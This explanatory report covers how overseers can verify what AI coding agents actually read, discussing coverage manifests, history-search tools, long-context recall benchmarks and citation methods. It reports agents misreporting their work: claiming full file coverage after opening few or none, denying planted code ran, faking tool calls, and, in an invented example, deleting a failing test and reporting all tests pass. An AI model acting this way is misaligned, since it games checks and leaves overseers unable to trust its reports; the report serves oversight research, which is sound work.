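A map's accuracy depends on its rule for what counts as read. *RepoMirage* (2026), a test of how coding agents reason about large projects, counts a file only if a command showed the agent some of its contents, not just its name. Even this rule can overstate how much an agent read. The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines* reports on a benchmark in which agents found the right file but missed the crucial lines, so a count of files can look much better than a count of lines.

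*agentcov*, another tool for mapping what coding agents read, separates lines the agent opened directly from lines that only appeared in search results. It also lists the project's text files that the agent never read, which requires the kind of inventory a manifest should start from. If it can't interpret a command that seems to read a file, it records the event as unknown instead of counting the whole file as read.

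Tools that guess what an agent read can be badly wrong. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) examines how four coding agents treat a project's rules file. For Codex, the author's transcript parser marked the file as read in every step, including 36 steps where the file didn't exist. For Claude Code, the author counted how often it explicitly opened the file, 23 times in 60 steps under one condition and 49 in 60 under another, and warned that these counts weren't a read rate. An agent's software can load a file without a visible command, so counting commands can miss text that the model received.

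Smyth and colleagues decide whether an agent read any part of a file by searching the results it received for lines unique to that file, ignoring differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing. This works for any command because it doesn't require interpreting the command, and it also allows for output that the software cut short. However, a line that appears in two files counts for neither, and logs contain many repeated lines. For log queries, it would be simpler for the search tool to record the position of everything it returns.

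### A search tool that counts its matches

Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, built a tool for searching an agent's own history that already returns much of this information. It keeps every message, tool output and compaction summary in a plain text log. After the first compaction, the agent can search that log for a word or a pattern of characters.

The output starts with the number of matching lines, broken down by source, for example three in tool outputs and one in a summary. The breakdown is useful because a match in a summary is only something the agent wrote earlier. The matches follow, oldest first, each with its line number and the turn and tool call it came from. A page has ten matches by default and at most 30, and it can't exceed 6,000 characters. If there are more matches, the output gives the position to continue from. In the researchers' example, the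 last line gives the range shown, matches 1 to 4 of 4.

A search that runs for more than ten seconds ends with an error, whereas Elasticsearch by default returns partial results when a search times out. The history tool also leaves out the records of earlier searches, which would otherwise add repeats of the same matches to the count.

This tool would have shown the agent in the last row of the earlier table that it had read 10 of 200 matches. Reading the rest would take at least 19 more pages of ten, and an agent with a limited number of turns might well stop sooner. But the software would record where the agent stopped, and could copy "10 of 200 matches read" into a manifest without prompting the agent for the count.

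Some gaps would remain. The tool clips a long line to 300 characters around the match, so if an agent chained many commands on one line, a search that matched the first command could cut off a deletion at the end. A manifest should list such a line as truncated. The total also covers only lines that match the pattern. A total of zero means that no line matched, but the log could still contain the deletions the overseer asked about. Yang, Shi and Zhao acknowledge that word search may work less well when no explicit pattern identifies the relevant text.

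In their experiments, the researchers fed a small model service logs and other records, between 33,000 and 968,000 tokens at a time, then asked it questions. The model's window held about 33,000 tokens. On the service logs, it answered 6.6% of questions correctly when it had only its own summaries and 95.3% when it could search the full history. Before reinforcement learning, it scored 75.0% with the same search tool. The log and the tool were equally complete before and after training, so the improvement came from the model using them better.

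In another of their tests, which is closer to an overseer's task, the same model searched 208 recorded runs of other agents to answer 2,496 questions and got about 46% right. Training did not help here, and the researchers note that these questions require reasoning about causes and changes of state. A larger model would probably do better, but finding a line is clearly a different skill from working out what happened.

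### Whether the agent's own account can serve as the manifest

Asking the agent what it read would be much easier. *ContextBench* (2026), a benchmark for how coding agents find relevant code, requires some of its agents to list every source file they examined, with exact line ranges, before submitting a fix. The list has nearly the same format as a manifest, but the instructions exclude test files, so even an accurate list would omit any test files the agent read.

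Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of an agent's work appears in a report it writes without such a format. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which real developers worked with coding agents. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls, 83% of them from Claude Code. The researchers treated the agent's last message in each session as its report and had a language model split the reports into 20,641 claims.

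They then matched the claims to the log. If a claim named a file or a command, a rule linked it to the first logged action on that target. A language model handled the claims that the rules couldn't place, which was slightly more than half. Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim matched:

omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim ÷ all actions in the log).

Across the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, mean omission was 0.906, so on average a report referred to about one action in eleven.

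Any summary has to leave things out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich agree that a report mentioning every action would be as long as the log, and say they are interested in how much shorter the reports are and what they lack. But their method also builds in a good part of the result, because a claim can match at most one action. "I read all 40 configuration files" would account for one action and leave 39 omitted. The median session had 59 actions and four claims. In a session of that size, omission could not fall below 1 − 4/59, or 0.932, even if every claim were true.

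The matching is also unreliable. The researchers checked 99 of the language model's verdicts by hand and agreed with only 56%, mostly because the model accepted claims that the log didn't support. They argue, fairly, that this leniency can only make omission look lower than it is, but the limit of one action per claim makes it look higher. The omission figure of 0.906 is best treated as a measure of the reports' brevity, which isn't a fault in itself.

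The content of the claims matters more for a manifest. About 63% described an action and 32% an outcome, such as a fixed bug. Only 5.3%, or 1,075 claims, described something the agent had not done. That is about one for every five reports, and it includes every kind of denial, such as "I did not modify the config". A statement that the agent left 40 transcripts unopened would belong in this group, and an overseer needs that statement to judge a "no" answer.

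The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 2,327 sessions that had a plan, a log and a report, and compared the order of actions that each report implied with the order in the plan and in the log. They found a correlation of 0.55 but don't know what causes it. An agent that set out to read every transcript and stopped halfway might therefore describe the search it had intended.

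### A short summary can still state its scope

An agent can report its coverage honestly in a few lines. In one run recorded by Smyth and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 had to review 240 mathematical proofs. It reported that it had read 74 line by line, gave the number for each of three folders, and named 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap. The transcript confirmed that it had opened all 74. Such a short report could account for all 240 files, which largely answers the objection that summaries must leave things out.

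Such reports were uncommon, even though the prompts asked agents to describe how they had scoped the review. Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed full coverage, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the unopened files. In one run, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent opened a single proof and reported reading all 240 in full. Other reports were misleading but contained no false statements. For example, a GPT-5.6-terra agent truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program, but it had never opened 85 of them.

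The researchers deliberately made these tasks demanding because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the rates to all agent work. Still, log stores also tend to be large and spread over many files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six models to use sub-agents in 600 runs and forbade it in another 600. With sub-agents, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, but the share of them that misled the reader rose from 81% to 94%. Misleading reports still fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs, because fewer reviews were incomplete.

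Agents also misreport things other than coverage. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 hand-checked reports from SWE-chat. In another 2026 study, *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, a planted file took the place of a software module that the agent's program loaded. Thirteen final reports mentioned the problem, but three of them denied that the planted code had run, although independent logs had recorded it running 2, 6 and 19 times in those trials.

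Software can catch many such errors if it has the log. Yang, He and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the record of the work. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. An overseer could run a similar check on an agent's account of its search, but this requires an independent record of the search, which can supply the coverage figures directly.

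### What the surrounding software has to record

The software should record an inventory of the logs before the agent runs its first command. For every command, it should store which text reached the model after all cuts and whether the command failed. For a search, it should also store the pattern, the files searched, the total number of matches and the number returned. Line positions take much less space than copies of the text, but the software also needs to store a fingerprint of each file, because a position may point to different text if the file later changes.

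Sub-agents' reads need to be recorded too. Smyth and colleagues had to collect sub-agents' session records separately because each company's software stores them differently. Without those records, a file that only a sub-agent opened would appear unread, and the main agent's statement would be the only evidence that it was opened.

The software should also record each compaction. Smyth and colleagues count text as seen once it enters the agent's context, even if it later drops out. In a long search, the agent may write its answer when only a summary of the early transcripts remains. A summary can preserve very little of the detail, as the 6.6% score on the service logs shows. A manifest should therefore distinguish text that was still in the context when the agent answered from text that had dropped out by then.

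The agent must not be able to edit any of this. Smyth and colleagues, drawing on METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face, report that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. By default, *agentcov* keeps its event log in a folder inside the project, where a coding agent may have permission to write. This is fine for a developer who wants to know where to look next, but an overseer who suspects misconduct needs a log stored where the agent cannot edit it.

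The agent can still usefully explain why it chose a pattern or stopped early, because line counts don't show this. The manifest should label these explanations as the agent's own and keep them separate from the recorded figures.

Even a perfect record describes only the model's input. *ambits*, another tool that maps what a coding agent has read, is advertised as showing how much of a project the agent "actually understands", but a session log can't establish that. When relevant evidence appeared in their results, the web search agents in the study that The Decoder describes used it less than a third of the time. Smyth and colleagues found that agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had entered their context, and 1.8% of the time when it had not. An unread line on the map is therefore a strong reason to doubt a "no", but the model may still have missed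 what was in a line marked as read.

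## Text that was supplied to the model but missed

Researchers measure how much of the supplied text a model misses by giving it long texts whose contents they already know. The strongest models of 2026 almost always find a specified passage among a million tokens, but models do much worse at counting, detecting omissions or connecting distant events.

### Finding a planted passage

The simplest test, called a needle in a haystack, inserts a known fact into a long text and asks the model a question that only this fact answers. Repeating the test with different text lengths and insertion points measures recall for each combination. *HELMET* (2024), a collection of long-text tests, placed the fact at six evenly spaced depths in texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

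The best-known result of this kind comes from *Lost in the Middle* (2023). According to *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), the researchers placed the document containing an answer at different positions among irrelevant documents. They also had models look up a value in a long list of key-value pairs. In both tasks, models did best when the information was near the beginning or end and worst when it was in the middle.

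Newer tests use decoys that resemble the target. In MRCR, a long conversation contains several identical requests, such as for a poem on the same topic, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that, with eight such requests, the model of that name scored 100% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on those of 512,000 to a million. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and 73.8%. The newest models now retrieve clearly specified passages with few errors.

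The position of text in the input still matters for some recent models. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested nine models on school maths problems hidden in filler text. A Qwen model solved 4% of the problems when they were in the middle of about 8,000 tokens, and Kimi k2.5 solved 40%. When a second copy of the problem was added at the end, all nine models came within four percentage points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end. The models could therefore solve the problems but often failed to act on one in the middle. This is a harsher test than a log query, where the question is normally outside the log.

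The pattern also varies with the task. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual long-text benchmark, accuracy on word and paragraph tasks was lowest in the middle, but most models did best there when they had to fit a missing sentence into the text. The researchers attribute this exception to superficial cues. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that text can be hard for a model to use and still contain the answer, so these results don't show that a tool can safely cut the middle out of a long log.

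### Noticing that something is missing

Overseers sometimes ask about absences, such as which agents changed code without running the tests. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a very simple version of noticing what is missing. Models were given an original document and a copy with about 10% of its elements removed, and were asked to list the missing elements. The 4,302 tasks used poems, number sequences and GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. The original and the copy together averaged only 5,000 tokens, and a short conventional program could have found every omission.

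Of the 14 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average F1 score, 71.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 69.6%, both using extra reasoning. On pull requests, the task closest to an agent's log, no model scored above 40%.

Fu and colleagues tested whether the task was hard simply because it involved many small edits by asking three of the models to find added lines instead of removed ones. The models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on pull requests. Scores were 56.9% lower on average when they had to find omissions. Omissions were also harder to find when there were fewer of them, which is discouraging for an overseer looking for one missing step.

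Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its input, because a deleted passage leaves nothing to attend to. In support of this, putting the words "missing line" at each gap raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average from 66.9% to 83.3%. A log-query tool should probably mark its own cuts in the text for the same reason, or the model may treat a truncated test report as complete.

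These models are old, and the AbsenceBench leaderboard still lists only the original 14. More recent work suggests that the weakness has lessened but not disappeared. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested how well models review lists of acceptable answers. Small models caught wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones, while for a frontier model the ratio was about 1.4 to 1.5. But the frontier model also proposed additions to lists that were already complete, and its rate of catching omissions could not be distinguished from that false-alarm rate. It was more willing to add entries than the small models, but not clearly better at finding the missing ones.

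Checking one item at a time seems to help. In an example from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a model that judged whole notes passed all three versions of a clinical note. A fact-by-fact check identified the missing fact, and a physician agreed that it was missing. An overseer could similarly have the model quote the last test run in each transcript, then use ordinary software to list the transcripts with no quotation. The model would then be looking for something present, which it does better than noticing what is missing. This still requires full coverage of each transcript.

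### Counting across a whole log

To answer a question such as "how many test files did agents delete?", a model has to find every instance and count them. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability. Its synthetic part strings together short items, such as spam and non-spam text messages, each with a date and a user. The items carry no labels, so the model has to classify them before it can answer questions about totals, particular users or changes over time. The researchers chose items that are easy to classify individually so that failures would mostly reflect the length of the text.

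The other part uses transcripts of a televised Dungeons & Dragons game, for which fans had counted the dice rolls and spells by hand. Answers that aren't numbers must match exactly. The score for a numerical answer is multiplied by 0.75 for each unit of error, so a count that is off by five earns about 0.24.

| Model | Synthetic, 8,000 tokens | Synthetic, 128,000 tokens | Game transcripts, 55,000 tokens | Game transcripts, 175,000 tokens |
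|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |

The whole text fitted in these models' context windows, so coverage was 100% in every column. When Bertsch and colleagues supplied the correct label for each synthetic item, the scores of four models rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so most of the difficulty was in picking out the relevant items and combining them.

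The models lost some points by not answering. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% right. GPT-5.2's low scores therefore partly reflect caution. For an overseer, a refusal would be less dangerous than a confident wrong count, as long as the tool shows it. At the same length, Gemini 3 Pro used up its output limit while reasoning and returned nothing for 45% of the questions.

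GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower on the game transcripts when it worked as an agent with a keyword search tool and up to five steps than when it read them directly. Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that a program could solve the synthetic tasks by having a model label each item separately and then counting the labels. That design is better for counting deleted files, and Docent's queries already support it. The game transcripts are harder to divide because players may discuss one event over many turns or revise it later, as agents also do.

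### Understanding a long text as a whole

Other questions depend on how a situation develops. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on forty novels, ranging in length from under 32,000 tokens to over 128,000. The models had to summarise the plot, give every character's last known location and estimate how much time passes in the story. None kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens.

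"Stable" here means that a model's answers about the whole novel agree with answers assembled from its readings of single chapters. The researchers made this comparison because they had no human answer key. A low score means that the two disagree, and the chapter-based answer could be the wrong one. When the questions concerned only the first part of a novel, removing the rest improved the scores, which suggests that surplus text does harm even when it fits in the window. All seven models date from early 2025, so the 64,000-token limit shouldn't be applied to current models.

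*WildTrace* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and did have an answer key. Its 481 questions cover 214 long sources, including technical incident reports, in which the evidence was already spread across distant passages. For instance, a disaster may have resulted from an operating condition, a design flaw and a missed safety check that the report describes dozens of sections apart. The best of 18 systems scored 75.3%. Models often found the right facts but lost track of how they were related. One model got zero on a novel of about 950,000 tokens because the text exceeded its context window and the researchers never sent it. A table of scores alone would make this coverage failure look like a reading failure.

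*AgentLongBench* (2026) found that accuracy fell sharply as agents' runs grew longer and used tools more heavily. Models also did worse when the answer lay in dense tool output, even if the total length was the same. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed agent runs in which people had marked the earliest decisive mistake, typically 48 steps before the end. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model, the best of five methods identified the exact step in 13.2% of the runs. A stronger model might do better, but finding the origin of a failure is much harder than spotting a particular command. An overseer should therefore expect much lower recall when asking "where did this go wrong?" than when asking "did any agent run this command?".

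### What measured recall does to a negative answer

In the miss formula, *r* is recall, and a tool finds a single event with probability *c·r*. The table uses some of these scores as *r* for the invented store of 230 transcripts, again assuming a 10% starting chance of a deletion.

| Score used as *r* | Risk after a "no", 72% of tokens read | Risk after a "no", all tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| 0.963 (GPT-6 Astra, MRCR, 512,000 to 1 million tokens) | 3.3% | 0.4% |
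| 0.915 (GPT-5.6 Sol, MRCR, 256,000 to 512,000 tokens) | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| 0.738 (GPT-5.6 Sol, MRCR, 512,000 to 1 million tokens) | 5.0% | 2.8% |
| 0.132 (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, finding the decisive mistake) | 9.1% | 8.8% |

The differences between these values show why *r* has to come from a test that resembles the actual query. None of them is the true recall for deleted test files. The two rows for GPT-5.6 Sol differ only in text length, and with full coverage the longer texts triple the remaining risk. In the last row, reading the other 28% of the store would barely reduce the risk. The AbsenceBench and Oolong scores can't be used in the formula, because AbsenceBench's F1 also reflects false alarms and Oolong gives partial credit.

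A store with transcripts of different lengths needs more than one value of *r*. Suppose the tool read 23 million tokens in calls of under 200,000 tokens each, with a recall of 0.95, and another 20 million in longer calls, with a recall of 0.7. Its chance of finding the deletion is

(23 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.7) / 60 = 0.598.

A developer who measured recall only on the shorter calls would get 0.681 and would estimate the risk after a "no" at 3.4%, when it is 4.3%.

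### Planting deletions in a copy of the log

Developers can measure recall on their own logs by planting known events, much as Smyth and colleagues planted defects for agents to find. They would copy the log store, insert one deletion event at a random position in each of 50 transcripts, and run the tool with its usual question and settings. They would also run it on the unaltered copy to see how often it reports a deletion when none was planted. A person could then check whether those reports are false alarms or real deletions.

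If developers scatter the plants at random over all the tokens in the store, the test measures *c·r*, and the tool in the example should find about 32 of the 50. Of the remaining 18, about 14 would be in text the model never received, and the model would overlook about four. To measure *r* alone, developers should count only the plants that reached the model, which requires the same records as a manifest.

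Fifty plants give only a rough estimate of recall. If all 50 reach the model and it finds 45, recall is 0.9, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.79 to 0.96. With full coverage, the risk that a "no" is wrong could be from 0.4% to 2.3%.

A more serious limit is that planted events may be easier to find than real ones. Chen and colleagues warn that inserted evidence can stand out by its position, its style or the words it shares with the question. A bare command to delete `test_login.py` is easy to find when the question is about deleted tests. A real deletion may be one line in a clean-up script's output, followed by a test report with one test fewer. Developers could make more realistic plants by having an agent delete a test during a fresh run and adding the whole transcript to the copy. This takes more work and still covers only the kinds of deletion the developers thought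 of.

The same method works for queries about things that didn't happen. To evaluate a query about agents that skipped the tests, developers can remove the test run and any later mention of it from some transcripts, then check whether the tool lists those transcripts.

### Whether reading in segments restores recall

If models overlook more in longer texts, giving them shorter ones should help. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, examined when this is true. In their set-up, several copies of a model each read one piece of a text, and another copy merges the results. They express the share of the ideal score that such a system keeps as a product:

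share kept = task share × merging share × reading share.

The task share is what remains after splitting the text, assuming every later step is perfect. The merging share falls when the model combines good partial results badly, and the reading share falls when it makes mistakes within a piece. Splitting raises the reading share but can lower the other two. Xu and colleagues show that splitting must perform better beyond some length if a single model's losses grow faster than linearly with text length while the loss per piece stays bounded. In their experiments, weaker models reading pieces could outperform GPT-4o reading the whole text.

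Suppose a model finds a single deletion with probability 0.7 when it reads a long transcript whole, and 0.9 when it reads the transcript in three equal segments. In the two-step deletion, the agent moves the test file and later empties the folder. If the two passages fall independently at random, the chance that they share a segment is one in three, so a tool that judges each segment separately finds the deletion with probability 0.9 × 1/3, or 0.3. Reading the transcript whole would be better if it found more than 30% of such deletions. Related steps often occur close together, which would raise the figure for segments, and overlapping segments would help when a boundary falls between the steps.

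Giving the segment readers a different question from the overall one can recover some of the loss. One of Xu and colleagues' tasks was to find the second-smallest number in a long text. Asking each reader for the second-smallest number in its segment would fail, so the planning model's prompt requested the two smallest, and the merging step chose the final answer. For deleted tests, each reader could list every test file that an agent moved, renamed or deleted and every folder it emptied. The merging step could then connect the move with the emptied folder. This works only if the developer or the planning model identifies in advance which harmless-looking steps might matter.

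A model can also decide how to split the text. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), the text stays outside the model's context, and the model writes code to inspect it and calls itself on pieces. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction of that work, reports that in the original experiments, recall of single planted facts was near 100% with or without this method, but the method greatly improved results on the Oolong benchmark. The reproduction also found that models could make redundant calls, which led to long delays, high token use and replies in broken formats.

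Xu and colleagues choose the piece size by testing several sizes, each on a few random documents, and keeping the one that scores best. Developers of a log-query tool could do the same with planted deletions, but some of these should take two steps that are far apart in the log. If every planted deletion were a single command, the test would favour short pieces and wouldn't show what short pieces miss.

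## Methods for citing the exact passage behind a statement

A tool that reports a deleted test should also show the overseer where to look. Scout's references lead to a whole message, and Docent's may do the same. Researchers have developed several ways to link a statement to the few sentences behind it. They tested these methods mostly on articles, reports and other documents, so we can use the scores to compare the methods but not to predict how well they would work on agent logs.

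### How LongBench-Cite sets and scores the task

*LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) set out a form of the task that later studies adopted. Software splits a long text into sentences and numbers them. The model receives the numbered text with a question and writes its answer as a series of statements. After each statement, it gives the numbers of the supporting sentences, singly or as a range such as 6–8. Software can turn these numbers into positions in the text, so the citations provide span-level provenance. Earlier work cited fixed chunks of text, which often begin or end in the middle of a sentence.

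Their benchmark, LongBench-Cite, takes 1,000 questions from existing collections.

| Source | Task | Questions | Average length of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiFieldQA | Answer from one document | 150 English, 200 Chinese | 4,559 words; 6,701 characters |
| HotpotQA | Combine several Wikipedia articles | 200 | 9,151 words |
| DuReader | Combine several Chinese search results | 200 | 15,768 characters |
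| GovReport | Summarise a government report | 200 | 8,734 words |
| LongBench-Chat | Handle varied real requests | 50 | 35,571 words or characters |

GPT-4o judges the citations, and software computes four figures from its verdicts:

- **Citation recall** is an average over statements. A statement scores 1 if its cited sentences together fully support it, 0.5 if they support part of it, and 0 if they don't support it. An uncited statement scores 1 if it only introduces, links or sums up other statements, and 0 otherwise.
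- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support at least part of their statement.
- **Citation F1** combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).
- **Citation length** is the average number of tokens in a cited snippet.

Citation recall differs from the recall *r* in the miss formula. A model can miss nine of ten deletions and still have perfect citation recall if its citations support its statements about the tenth.

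The invented excerpt below, from one transcript, shows how the scoring works.

| Line | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | The test suite finishes with 41 passes and 1 failure, in `test_login.py`. |
| 2 | The agent writes that it will tidy the test folder. |
| 3 | The agent runs `git rm tests/test_login.py`. |
| 4 | The command prints `rm 'tests/test_login.py'`. |
| 5 | The test suite finishes with 41 passes and no failures. |
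| 6 | The agent reports that all tests pass. |

An overseer asks what happened to the failing test, and the model answers in four statements.

| Statement | Lines cited | Recall score | Relevant citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted `test_login.py` after the test failed. | 3 | 0.5, because line 3 doesn't show the failure | 1 of 1 |
| It then reported that all tests passed. | 2, 6 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
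| It never told the user about the deletion. | None | 0 | None given |
| In short, the agent removed a failing test. | None | 1, as a summary | None given |

Recall is 2.5/4, or 0.625. Precision is 2/3, so F1 is 0.645. If the model had also cited line 1 for the first statement, all three figures would be 0.75.

The third statement has no supporting line because it is about something the agent didn't do. The model could cite lines 1–6 as a single range, and a judge could then confirm that the agent never tells the user about the deletion in those lines. Zhang, Bai and colleagues measure citation length partly to discourage models from citing the whole text for everything, but the whole text is the right citation for a claim about an absence, just as a "no" depends on every unit the model read. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) uses the benchmark's 585 English questions to study the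 effects of citation size.

When Zhang, Bai and colleagues scored 1,064 statements and 909 citations by hand, the GPT-4o judge matched their recall scores 75.0% of the time and their precision scores 88.8% of the time. A gap of one or two points between methods therefore means little. GPT-4o tended to be stricter than people because cited sentences often contained unclear references such as "he" or "our method". Log lines such as "removed it" would cause the same problem.

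### Citing while writing the answer

The simplest method is to prompt the model to cite sentence numbers as it writes. In 2024 the results were mediocre. GPT-4o averaged an F1 of 65.6, and its typical citation was 220 tokens long, or about six sentences. Llama-3.1-8B scored 19.7, and open models like it often broke the required format. Answers also tended to get worse when models had to cite at the same time, with GPT-4o's correctness score falling by 12%.

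Zhang, Bai and colleagues responded by training two small models on 44,600 examples, which they generated with another model, GLM-4:

1. GLM-4 wrote a question about a document and answered it without citations.
2. A search tool used the sentences of the answer to find related 128-token chunks of the document.
3. GLM-4 chose the chunks that supported each statement, then the exact sentences within and around those chunks.
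4. Software discarded any example in which fewer than 20% of the statements had citations.

The resulting LongCite-8B scored 72.0, with citations averaging 85 tokens. Training on citations also improved the answers. LongCite-8B scored 71.7 for correctness, compared with 67.6 for the same base model trained on the same questions without citations. The researchers' other model, LongCite-9B, drew more evenly on the whole text than its counterpart trained without citations, which tended to rely on the beginning. The researchers suggest that the sentence numbers help a model keep track of which parts it has already used.

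One comparison shows why good citations can't replace a coverage manifest. GLM-4 answered the benchmark's questions twice, once from the full text and once from only the sentences a search tool had retrieved.

| What GLM-4 read | Citation F1, all questions | Citation F1, report summaries | Correctness, report summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole text | 65.4 | 87.1 | 59.4 |
| Retrieved sentences only | 79.1 | 91.1 | 29.0 |

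With less text to choose from, the model cited more accurately, but its summaries were half as good.

### Testing a citation by removing text

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, found a way to score citations without a human or a second model as judge. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so software can calculate how likely the model was to write a given statement from a given text. SelfCite recalculates that probability after changing the text. If the cited sentences matter, the statement should become less likely when they are gone. If they are enough, it should stay likely when everything else is gone:

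necessity = log *p*(statement | full text) − log *p*(statement | text without the cited sentences)

sufficiency = log *p*(statement | cited sentences only) − log *p*(statement | full text)

When the two are added, the full-text term cancels:

score = log *p*(statement | cited sentences only) − log *p*(statement | text without the cited sentences).

Suppose the probability with all six lines is 0.60 for the statement that the agent deleted `test_login.py` after the test failed. The other probabilities in this table are also invented. Real ones would be far smaller, but only their ratios affect the score.

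| Lines cited | Probability with only these lines | Probability without these lines | Necessity | Sufficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.10 | −0.92 |
| 1, 3 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 1.79 | −0.09 | 1.70 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 3.40 | −0.03 | 3.37 |

Removing line 3 alone has little effect, because the command's output in line 4 still shows the deletion. Logs often repeat the same event, which can appear in a command, its output, a later summary and the final report. A citation that includes both copies scores higher.

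Chuang and colleagues used the score in two ways. In the first experiment, LongCite-8B generated ten candidate citations for each statement, of which 4.8 on average were different, and software kept the one with the highest score. They excluded candidates of more than 384 tokens unless these were single sentences. This raised the average F1 on LongBench-Cite from 73.8 to 77.5. (The 73.8 comes from their own run of LongCite-8B, which did slightly better than the published 72.0.)

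They also trained the model to prefer the selected citations over its original ones, using answers to 2,000 questions. The trained model scored 77.9 without generating extra candidates, and 79.1 when it also generated and selected candidates. The selected citations were slightly longer than the originals, so a model could learn to produce longer citations instead of better ones. To prevent this, the researchers padded the rejected citations with random nearby sentences. Without the padding, F1 on HotpotQA fell from 71.5 to 60.5, and the average citation length rose from 106 tokens to 153.

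Both halves of the score contributed. F1 on HotpotQA rose from 64.1 with no selection to 66.6 with selection by necessity alone, 67.0 by sufficiency alone, and 68.8 by both. But the training texts were at most 25,600 tokens, about a tenth of the average transcript in the invented store. A more recent method, *REFACT* (2026), trains a model to restate facts from the source while it reasons. It also rewards sufficiency, favouring reasoning whose restated facts are enough to answer the question.

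### Estimating which passages caused a statement

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of attribution. Corroborative attribution finds text that supports a statement, and contributive attribution finds text that caused the model to write it. Often these are the same text, but they can differ when the model makes a mistake. Suppose an agent moves a test to an archive folder and the model reports that the agent deleted it. A search for support may return nothing, because no line supports that statement. A search for causes should find the line about the move, so the overseer can see that the model misread it.

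ContextCite looks for causes in an answer that the model has already written:

1. Software removes a random selection of sentences from the text. Each sentence has an even chance of staying.
2. The model reads what is left, and software calculates the probability of the original statement.
3. After 32 to 256 repetitions, software fits a simple equation to the results.

The equation is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ,

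where *vᵢ* is 1 if sentence *i* stayed in and 0 if software removed it. The weight *wᵢ* is the sentence's attribution score. The fitting method, called lasso, penalises weights other than zero, so it looks for an explanation in terms of a few sentences. This is why so few repetitions can be enough. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, the text had 98 sentences, and 32 extra model calls identified the two that were mainly responsible for the response. Removing the sentences one at a time would have taken 98 calls.

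Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They removed the sentences that each attribution method ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the statement fell. ContextCite with 32 calls matched or beat the alternatives, including methods based on the model's attention. On LongBench-Cite, Chuang and colleagues measured an F1 of 64.3 for ContextCite with 32 calls and 68.9 with 256, both well below SelfCite's score. However, that benchmark measures whether cited text supports a statement, and ContextCite isn't designed to find supporting text.

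With the simple equation, an overseer can't tell from the weights whether one of two passages is enough to support a statement or both are necessary, and this weakness matters for logs. If lines 3 and 4 each establish the deletion on their own, and losing both lowers the left-hand side by 4, the fit gives each line a weight of 2, apart from the effect of the penalty. In the two-step deletion, if the statement needs both passages and losing either lowers the left-hand side by 4, each passage also gets a weight of 2. Removing one passage at a time would separate the cases, but it would give duplicated lines a score of zero, as if neither mattered.

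Later research has concentrated on reducing computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the effect of removing each passage in turn, partly by using a smaller model in place of the original, although its attributions are less faithful to the original model. *TracLLM* (2025) adapts attribution to long texts, where older methods were inaccurate, computationally demanding or both.

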